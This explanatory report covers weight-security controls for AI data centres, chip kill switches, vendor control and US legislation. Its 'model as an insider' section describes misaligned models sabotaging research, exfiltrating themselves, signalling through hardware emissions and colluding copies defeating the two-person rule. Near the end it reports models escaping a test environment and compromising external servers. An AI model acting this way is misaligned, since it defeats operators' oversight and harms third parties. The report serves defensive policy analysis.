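Rotation makes it harder for colluding insiders to plan a theft for a particular day. But if they are patient, they will probably be assigned to the same shift eventually, so the amount they could take in one day also matters.

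Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a private company can't vet people as thoroughly as a government can, and they think government help may be necessary. Because of California's privacy laws, they also aren't sure that the monitoring is feasible in the state, where several of the leading AI companies are based.

Even good monitoring misses some insiders. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data. The finding supports asking colleagues to report concerns, but it also suggests that nobody had noticed anything in most cases.

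RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights couldn't be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or impractical.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Model weights are harder to smuggle out than most secrets because of their size. As IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out, nobody can memorise terabytes of weights or read them out over the phone. The SL5 draft therefore limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it should hold even if an attacker takes over the software undetected.

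Thiergart and colleagues haven't chosen a figure. In 2024, RAND gave 400 kilobytes per hour as an example for a server that lets researchers run their own code on the weights. As an illustration, a model of 1 terabyte (10¹² bytes) would take

10¹² ÷ 400,000 = 2.5 million hours,

or about 285 years, to leave at that rate.

A thief may not need the whole file, however, because a compressed copy can perform well and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore recommends assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file's size. Stealing a tenth would still take about 29 years, by which time the model would presumably be of little interest.

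RAND also suggests allowing each researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. The quota is very effective against one dishonest researcher, who would need 83 years to take a terabyte of weights. It is much less effective if all 50 account holders conspire, because together they could take the terabyte in 20 months, or a tenth of it, if that were enough, in two months.

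The harder problem is setting the limit high enough for legitimate work. Suppose an AI company runs 10,000 copies of its model as automated researchers, each producing 100 tokens (pieces of words) per second, at about four bytes per token. Together they produce 4 megabytes of text per second. A limit that lets that text out would also let out a terabyte of weights in just under three days.

Thiergart and colleagues anticipate this and suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers, or sending out only high-level plans for less capable models to carry out. They also acknowledge that the approach assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave.

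RAND's experts also disagreed about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Both sides could be right about different systems. The limit looks practical for a small research team studying a model, but much less so for a company whose AI models do most of the research.

The limit would also disrupt training across several sites. Data that exceeds it has to travel between enclaves on encrypted storage devices, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make such training infeasible. They mention daily deliveries of training updates as a speculative workaround.

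The limit does little to protect ideas, because an engineer can walk out with a model's architecture or a better training method in their head. RAND has since published a separate framework for protecting these "algorithmic insights", which lists 44 ways to attack them.

### A model as an insider

Thiergart and colleagues count AI models as possible insiders. A misaligned model, meaning one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the data centre. They call this "a distinct form of insider threat", though version 0.1 has no controls specific to it. They expect the defences against foreign states to address much of this threat as well.

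That is probably true of the enclaves. The model can't physically open a case, so tamper sensors are largely irrelevant to it. But the outbound limit does restrict how fast it can send data. Signed code makes it harder for the model to run a program of its own. The shielded racks may help too, because an advanced model might be able to vary the hardware's radio emissions to send a message.

Vetting doesn't work on AI models, and using them could also undermine the two-person rule. AI companies increasingly use models to write and check code, including security code. If one copy of a model proposes a change and another approves it, both signatures arguably come from the same insider, since the copies have the same weights and may have the same goals. At least one approver should therefore be a person who understands the change.

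This is also the easiest case for a kill switch, because the operator wants it to work. If the company notices in time that its model is trying to escape, its staff can delete the keys, clear the memory and cut the power.

### Two other plans for secure data centres

In August 2026, two years after concluding that SL5 was out of reach, RAND proposed a type of SL5 data centre that it says companies could build today with proven technology. The design is for inference (running a finished model), so it avoids the enormous data flows that training requires.

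The design divides the data centre into strictly separated parts. Data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, control the traffic between them. An ordinary connection that brings questions in could also carry weights out. A diode prevents this, though answers still need their own way out. Mathematical proofs cover the rules for exchanging data between the parts.

The software is also fixed, and few people can get near the machines, which removes much of the access that programmers and engineers would otherwise have. But staff can't easily change or improve anything, and RAND recommends the design mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It is the closest thing so far to a building-sized HSM, and like an HSM, it is secure partly because it does so little.

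NIST published its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in July 2026. It discusses insiders briefly and counts autonomous AI agents among them. It recommends human approval for critical actions and mentions that some high-security sites could limit the rate at which data enters and leaves. But it leaves buildings and personnel to a separate project, and it doesn't require accelerators to detect tampering or erase keys.

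Guo and Tomlinson recognise that the parties in a data centre may not trust one another. Users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator wants protection from harmful code. A kill switch adds a party outside the data centre, such as a regulator, who may need to stop all three.

### When the operator is the attacker

The SL5 controls protect the weights for the operator. Most of them fail if the operator's management decides to misuse the weights or ignore an order to shut down.

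| Control | Against one dishonest employee | Against the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | May reveal a reason for concern | The operator chooses whom to trust |
| Two-person rule | The employee needs an accomplice | The operator can instruct both people |
| Signed code | Reviewers have to approve the code | The operator can approve whatever it likes |
| Outbound limit | A theft could take decades | The operator can raise the limit or carry out a storage device |
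| Guards and alarms | Make secret access difficult | The guards work for the operator |
| Tamper response in the chip | Stops someone who opens the case | Still works if the operator can't disable it |

Tamper response survives best, so it is unfortunate that the draft leaves the choice of tamper mechanism to the operator.

The operator also has more money than the attacker in the draft, and doesn't need to break in. According to IAPS, companies building AI data centres plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, compared with the draft's $1 billion for a foreign operation.

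The draft lets the operator's chief security officer or site security manager approve its secure rooms, whereas the intelligence community's rules give that job to a government body. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. It might be adequate against burglars, because the operator would suffer from its own mistakes, but it is obviously inadequate if the operator is the suspect.

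The draft is meant to stop foreign states from stealing weights, and none of this is a criticism of it on those terms. But someone outside the company might be able to take over some of the controls. A regulator, for example, could certify the building or supply one of the two people who approve operations on the weights. One approver must be a fifth-level custodian, but the draft doesn't require the other to be a company employee.

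A separate RAND study describes four ways of getting AI companies to meet security standards. The government could enforce the standards, or approve only compliant companies for federal work. An industry consortium could certify its members, or companies could regulate themselves while cooperating more closely with the government. Government enforcement looks much the strongest option for a kill switch, because a company that has decided to defy an order to stop is unlikely to care about losing a certificate.

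Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, goes further and proposes data centres that the US government would own and run with companies, as it does its national laboratories. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, believes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would also fund the transfer of anti-tamper technology to industry, including some it has been reluctant to share.

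Government ownership would take the building, and perhaps the guards, out of the AI company's control, which would make a shutdown much easier to enforce. But the government would become the insider with the most access. RAND's 2024 analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker, and warns that protecting weights is much harder in countries whose intelligence services target domestic organisations.

The outbound limit may be the easiest control to use against an operator, because an outsider could install it where the cables leave the building. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers data centres whose owners may have hidden something in the servers that a trained inspector wouldn't find. It argues for tolerating small leaks, which makes the defences much cheaper. At 5 kilobits per second, sending out a model with 70 billion parameters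 would take more than three years, and sending out the terabyte model would take about 50. Outsiders would also have to search everyone leaving the building for storage devices, and the limit wouldn't affect copies that the operator already had elsewhere.

SL5 security could also make a kill switch harder to operate. A site with no outside connections can't receive a remote order to stop, and its guards may keep inspectors out. The limit on outbound data would also slow licensing. For each round of licences, 100,000 of Petrie's chips would send out 16 gigabytes of random numbers, which would take more than four and a half years at 400 kilobytes per hour. A courier could carry the numbers out on a storage device instead, but the guards couldn't easily tell them from encrypted weights.

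## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over control held by the chip vendor

An AI company is unlikely to give outsiders control over its chips unless a law requires it. The US Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which deals with security mechanisms on AI chips, but its purpose is to stop smuggling. It would help the government locate exported chips but would not require any way to switch them off. Much of the argument over the bill is about how much control a vendor should keep over chips it has sold, which matters for any kill switch.

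### What the bill would require

The first plan for the bill included an off-switch. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules for tracking chips after their sale and for preventing them from starting up without a proper export licence. TrendForce, a market research firm, noted that blocking unlicensed chips would be technically harder than tracking chips.

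The bill introduced in Congress required only the tracking. Senator Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the US Senate on 8 May, and Reuters (2025) reported that eight members of the House introduced their version a week later. The Senate bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would also have to tell the department if they learned that a chip had been moved, sent to a different user or tampered with. The rules covered chips being exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, so an AI company running its models in the United States would not have had to install anything.

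But the Senate text could still have led to remote disabling. It required the department to study, within a year, "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, ways to prevent tampering, and ways to check what a chip is computing. If the department found any of these appropriate, it would have had to require them within another two years. A kill switch could therefore have become compulsory within three years, with no further vote in Congress. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* carried a report with this interpretation of the bill. The study also had to include an estimate of the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale, which would be useful to anyone designing an enclosure.

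By July 2025 the drafters had backed away from this. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text, says that nothing in it directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. This wording doesn't forbid the department from requiring such mechanisms. The draft also doesn't direct the department to require location checks built into the hardware.

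The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main requirement, a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The department would have up to a year to impose it and could choose from several methods, including inspections and location signals. None of these three texts requires remote disabling.

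Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for by moving chips beforehand. Random or very short-notice inspections would work much better. The July draft also let an American company certify that all its chips were accounted for, if the department was satisfied with the company's control over them. Certification is a reasonable way to find out whether a warehouse in Malaysia has lost any chips, but it would be useless if the company itself were the suspect.

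### Locating a chip by timing its replies

The most technical option in the July draft is to ping the chip from a trusted server in a known place. The server could send the chip a random number, which the chip would sign with its identity key and send back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

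(200,000 × 0.01) ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore and would fail a 10-millisecond test.

The test works only if the chip's identity key stays secret. Anyone with a copy of the key could use another machine in Singapore to answer for the chip, so tamper response would help here too. Senator Cotton's office conceded in a March 2026 letter that "no tool is foolproof".

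A chip can also stay offline. The authorities would know that it had stopped responding, but it would keep working, whereas one of Petrie's chips would halt once its licences ran out. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, checked before a chip could connect. That would bring back something like the second half of his original plan.

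### Whether the technology exists

Foster said in 2025 that tracking technology was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, according to TrendForce, but its task is easier because it controls the data centres and wants the reported locations to be accurate.

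In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, published on 3 March 2026, John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, opposed blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". CCIA and other trade associations asked lawmakers to evaluate the options with NIST and the industry before requiring anything.

The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, replied that Nvidia had already called location verification in software "technically feasible to develop" and that working prototypes existed on H100s. The associations wanted the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. The Center called this a Catch-22 because the associations also opposed deploying it.

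In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review about his private discussions with Nvidia. He said its representatives never put anything in writing, but responded to the tracking measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster isn't a neutral witness, because he wants his bill to pass, but his account fits what Nvidia has done. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 it said that neoclouds (specialist companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States would have to use the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

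The supporters seem right that a chip can report its location. The association has a better case if "feasible" means that the check must withstand a smuggler with a good laboratory, because a prototype on an honest operator's H100 doesn't test that. Even then, the committee's version of the bill accepts inspections, which aren't new.

### The route into the defence bill

The House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June 2026, six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support, arguing that better checks would speed up export approvals and increase sales. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* contrasts their letter with lobbying groups' claims that the requirements would hold the industry back.

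Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By early November it was in the Senate's package of possible additions, along with two other bills restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites a former congressional staff member who considered Nvidia the bill's biggest opponent. Lawmakers thought the bill's chances had improved after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. A spokesman for one of the groups supporting the bill said the remaining obstacle was the White House.

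On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Huang appeared before the committee the same day. Nvidia had once argued that nobody was smuggling its chips, but Huang now said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

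*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to include the bill in the defence package, and cites a Bloomberg report that the package could be released within days. As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was very likely to be in the package but was not yet law.

### The H20 and Nvidia's case against kill switches

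China has also objected to American control over its chips. In July 2025 the US government allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a less powerful AI chip designed for China, after what CPO Magazine describes as intense personal lobbying by Huang. China's Cyberspace Administration then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had back doors, PC Gamer reported. The regulators were concerned about "tracking and positioning", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The question was a fairly natural one, since the Chip Security Act had been before Congress for about two months.

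Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and in August its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a longer answer in English and Chinese. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* addresses American lawmakers at least as much as Chinese regulators. Reber argues that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure, so that one stolen secret or flaw could let an attacker shut down GPUs everywhere. Nvidia's GPUs are used in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as data centres.

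Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted people's communications but let the government decrypt them with keys held in escrow. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access damaged users' confidence in it.

Reber's argument is also about consent. He does not object to software that can find or wipe a lost phone, because the user chooses and controls it. He compares a kill switch in a GPU to buying a car for which the dealer "keeps a remote control for the parking brake".

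The worry about a single point of failure is well founded, which is why Petrie recommends a quorum of signers and separate keys for different batches of chips. Legislators could also exclude the hospital scanners from the law. The July draft would let the Commerce Department limit it to products marketed for AI data centres.

Clipper is a less convincing comparison because it stored secrets that could expose private conversations. Someone who stole the key for signing Petrie's licences could keep chips running but couldn't read anyone's data. Reber is right that secret back doors are dangerous, but legislators could avoid the secrecy by publishing a kill switch's rules and design, though the switch might still be a bad idea.

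The car comparison, by contrast, is accurate. A kill switch for AI chips is meant to work even when the operator doesn't want it to, so an optional program under the operator's control can't serve as one. Whether outside control is acceptable depends on how dangerous the model is and who holds that control. Nvidia itself has moved somewhat away from user control since 2025. Fleet Intelligence is now compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States and can track chips for US government audits, according to Faisal, although nothing suggests that it can disable them.

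Opponents also fear the effect on sales. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but argues that a government mandate would create the impression of growing US control over American AI technology. The H20 dispute supports this to some extent, since Chinese regulators were asking about tracking when no law required it. In their letter, the six companies instead predict that buyers and officials will trust the chips more if they can check the chips' location.

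Nvidia's denial is less reassuring because outsiders cannot check it. Chinese regulators had no full published specification to check it against, just as Gu and colleagues had none for the H100. Nvidia may well be telling the truth, but customers have to take its word for it. They would also have to take its word if a future law required a kill switch and Nvidia said it worked.

### What a vendor can do without opening the case

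An HSM's sensors protect it from attacks on the finished device. The vendor can change the device before it is finished, and can often change it afterwards by signing new firmware. The vendor could use this access to defeat a kill switch, for example to keep a favoured customer's chips running, or to misuse one to stop chips that should be working.

| Vendor's power | How it could defeat a kill switch | How it could misuse one |
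|---|---|---|
| Designs the chip | Build in an exception | Build in a way to stop the chip that customers don't know about |
| Signs firmware | Approve a version that ignores an order to stop | Approve a version that halts without a proper order |
| Installs identity keys | Keep copies, so that another machine can pass as an approved chip | Use the copies to make false reports about a customer's chips |
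| Runs the attestation services | Vouch for software that leaks the weights | Revoke a lawful customer's chips, so that they can't get the weights |
| Knows the design's flaws | Leave a flaw unfixed, or tell the customer about it | Use the flaw against a customer |

How much each power matters depends on the kill switch. Someone who can sign firmware could disable a kill switch that runs in firmware but couldn't alter the wiring of Petrie's security blocks, though the vendor would design that wiring. Copies of identity keys are most dangerous to a system that releases weights only to approved chips, because one false identity may be enough to obtain a readable copy of the weights.

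A single employee with access to the signing system might be able to misuse the vendor's control over its chips, even if the rest of the company is honest, unless the company has divided that access among several people. A government could also order the vendor to use that control, which is presumably what worried Chinese regulators about the H20. American officials have the reverse concern about any vendor that sells to both countries.

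Location checks under the Chip Security Act would have the same weakness. If the vendor writes the software that reports a chip's location and issues the key that signs the report, the government is relying on the vendor to catch its own customers. Nvidia's interests are mixed, because it earns revenue from chips that are later smuggled. On-site inspections are less convenient but don't depend on the vendor's software, which is a good reason to keep them in the bill.

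### Taking powers away from the vendor

Publishing the design, as the flexHEG proposal recommends for its guarantee processor, would let outside engineers look for flaws and hidden exceptions, and would remove most of the vendor's advantage from secret knowledge. But publication doesn't prove that the factory followed the design, and the vendor could still sign bad firmware later. Nvidia also has commercial reasons not to publish the design of an entire GPU. Publishing only the parts that control the kill switch would be more realistic, but it would work only if nothing in the unpublished parts could override them.

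Independent auditors could examine the circuits and firmware and watch the vendor install the keys, under a non-disclosure agreement that keeps the design confidential. The level 4 certification of IBM's 4758 was an audit of this kind, but an H100 is much more complex, so auditors would have to focus on a small part of it. Their approval would also apply only to the version they examined, so a vendor that issues new firmware every month would need a new audit every month, or at least a quick review of each change.

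A better defence against copied identity keys is for each chip to generate its own key, as the 4758 did, and never release the private half. The auditors would then need to check the circuit that generates the key, instead of watching a factory destroy copies for years. Someone would still have to certify that each public key belonged to a genuine chip, and a dishonest vendor could certify a fake. Requiring a second organisation to sign every certificate would make faking one harder.

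Imaging a sample of finished chips tests whether the factory built the approved design. If the vendor changed every chip, examining a handful should be enough, as long as the images are detailed enough to show the change. A few altered chips meant for one customer are much harder to find. Suppose that 50 chips in a batch of 100,000 contain a hidden exception. Inspectors who image 300 at random have only a 14% chance of picking one of them:

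1 − (1 − 50/100,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14

Inspectors would need to image about 5,800 chips for a 95% chance of including an altered one. Detailed imaging usually destroys the chip, so at an assumed $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $174 million. Sampling the suspicious customer's chips separately would be cheaper, if inspectors knew which customer to suspect. Even if the sample included an altered chip, ordinary images could miss alterations that affect how a transistor conducts without changing its shape. Imaging also can't detect bad firmware or a copied key.

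The vendor could not change firmware alone if the chip required several parties to sign each update, for example the vendor, a regulator and an independent laboratory. The other signers would need the source code and a way to confirm that it produces exactly the file they are signing. Otherwise, they would be approving whatever the vendor sent. The chip would also have to reject old firmware that carries only the vendor's signature.

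This protects against bad updates but can delay good ones. When someone finds a serious flaw, the vendor may want to release a fix within hours, but a slow or hostile regulator could leave every customer exposed. Requiring any two of the three signatures would keep any one party from having a veto, but it would let the regulator and the laboratory approve an update against the vendor's wishes. The regulator may want that power in an emergency, though vendors would surely fight it.

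| Remedy | Power it removes or weakens | Powers it leaves with the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Open design | Hiding flaws and exceptions in the published parts | Building something different; signing firmware; copying keys |
| Outside audit | Adding hidden features to the audited version | Changing the product afterwards |
| Key generated on the chip | Keeping a copy made at the factory | Certifying a fake chip |
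| Imaging a sample | Altering a large share of the chips unnoticed | Altering a few; signing firmware |
| Shared update keys | Changing firmware alone | Refusing to write an update; controlling the original hardware |

The remedies depend on one another. Shared update keys give no protection if the chip has a hidden circuit that accepts the vendor's signature alone, and inspectors can recognise such a circuit in an image only if they have the approved design to compare it with. Of the five, shared update keys and keys generated on the chip look like the best value, because each takes a power away from the vendor on every chip at once. Imaging is expensive, but it is the only remedy that examines what the factory made.

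None of them stops a vendor from withdrawing its support. Nvidia could shut down the services that attestation relies on, or stop fixing its chips' firmware, and its customers would have trouble replacing either. A second organisation could run a copy of the attestation service, but writing new firmware without the vendor's help would be much harder.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill, orders would go to the AI company without involving the chip vendor. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken out of a restricted testing environment and compromised servers belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

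The AI kill switch bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts and shut the whole system down. Sweezy (2026) explains in *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* that the bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. To be covered, a company must also offer the system to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Department of Homeland Security could order the company to slow the system or shut it down, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to James (2026) in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

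The smallest company covered, with annual revenue of $500 million, would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would take in about $137 million a day, and the fine would be about 15% of that. Its managers might decide to pay if they thought that stopping the model for a month would lose them the lead over a competitor.

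This approach has large practical advantages over anything built into a chip. It needs no new hardware, works with every make of accelerator, and could take effect long before vendors redesigned their products. It also covers American data centres, which the Chip Security Act does not. Most companies would probably obey, since the government can escalate from fines to court orders and, eventually, police.

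However, the operator's own staff would carry out the shutdown, so the order would fail if they secretly kept a copy running, and it couldn't stop a thief who had taken the weights abroad. The bill might not cover companies that keep a powerful model for internal use, because it applies to systems offered to third parties. It also exempts incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke a model into bad behaviour. Depending on how it defines red-teaming, the bill might not cover another incident like the one at OpenAI, which happened during internal testing.
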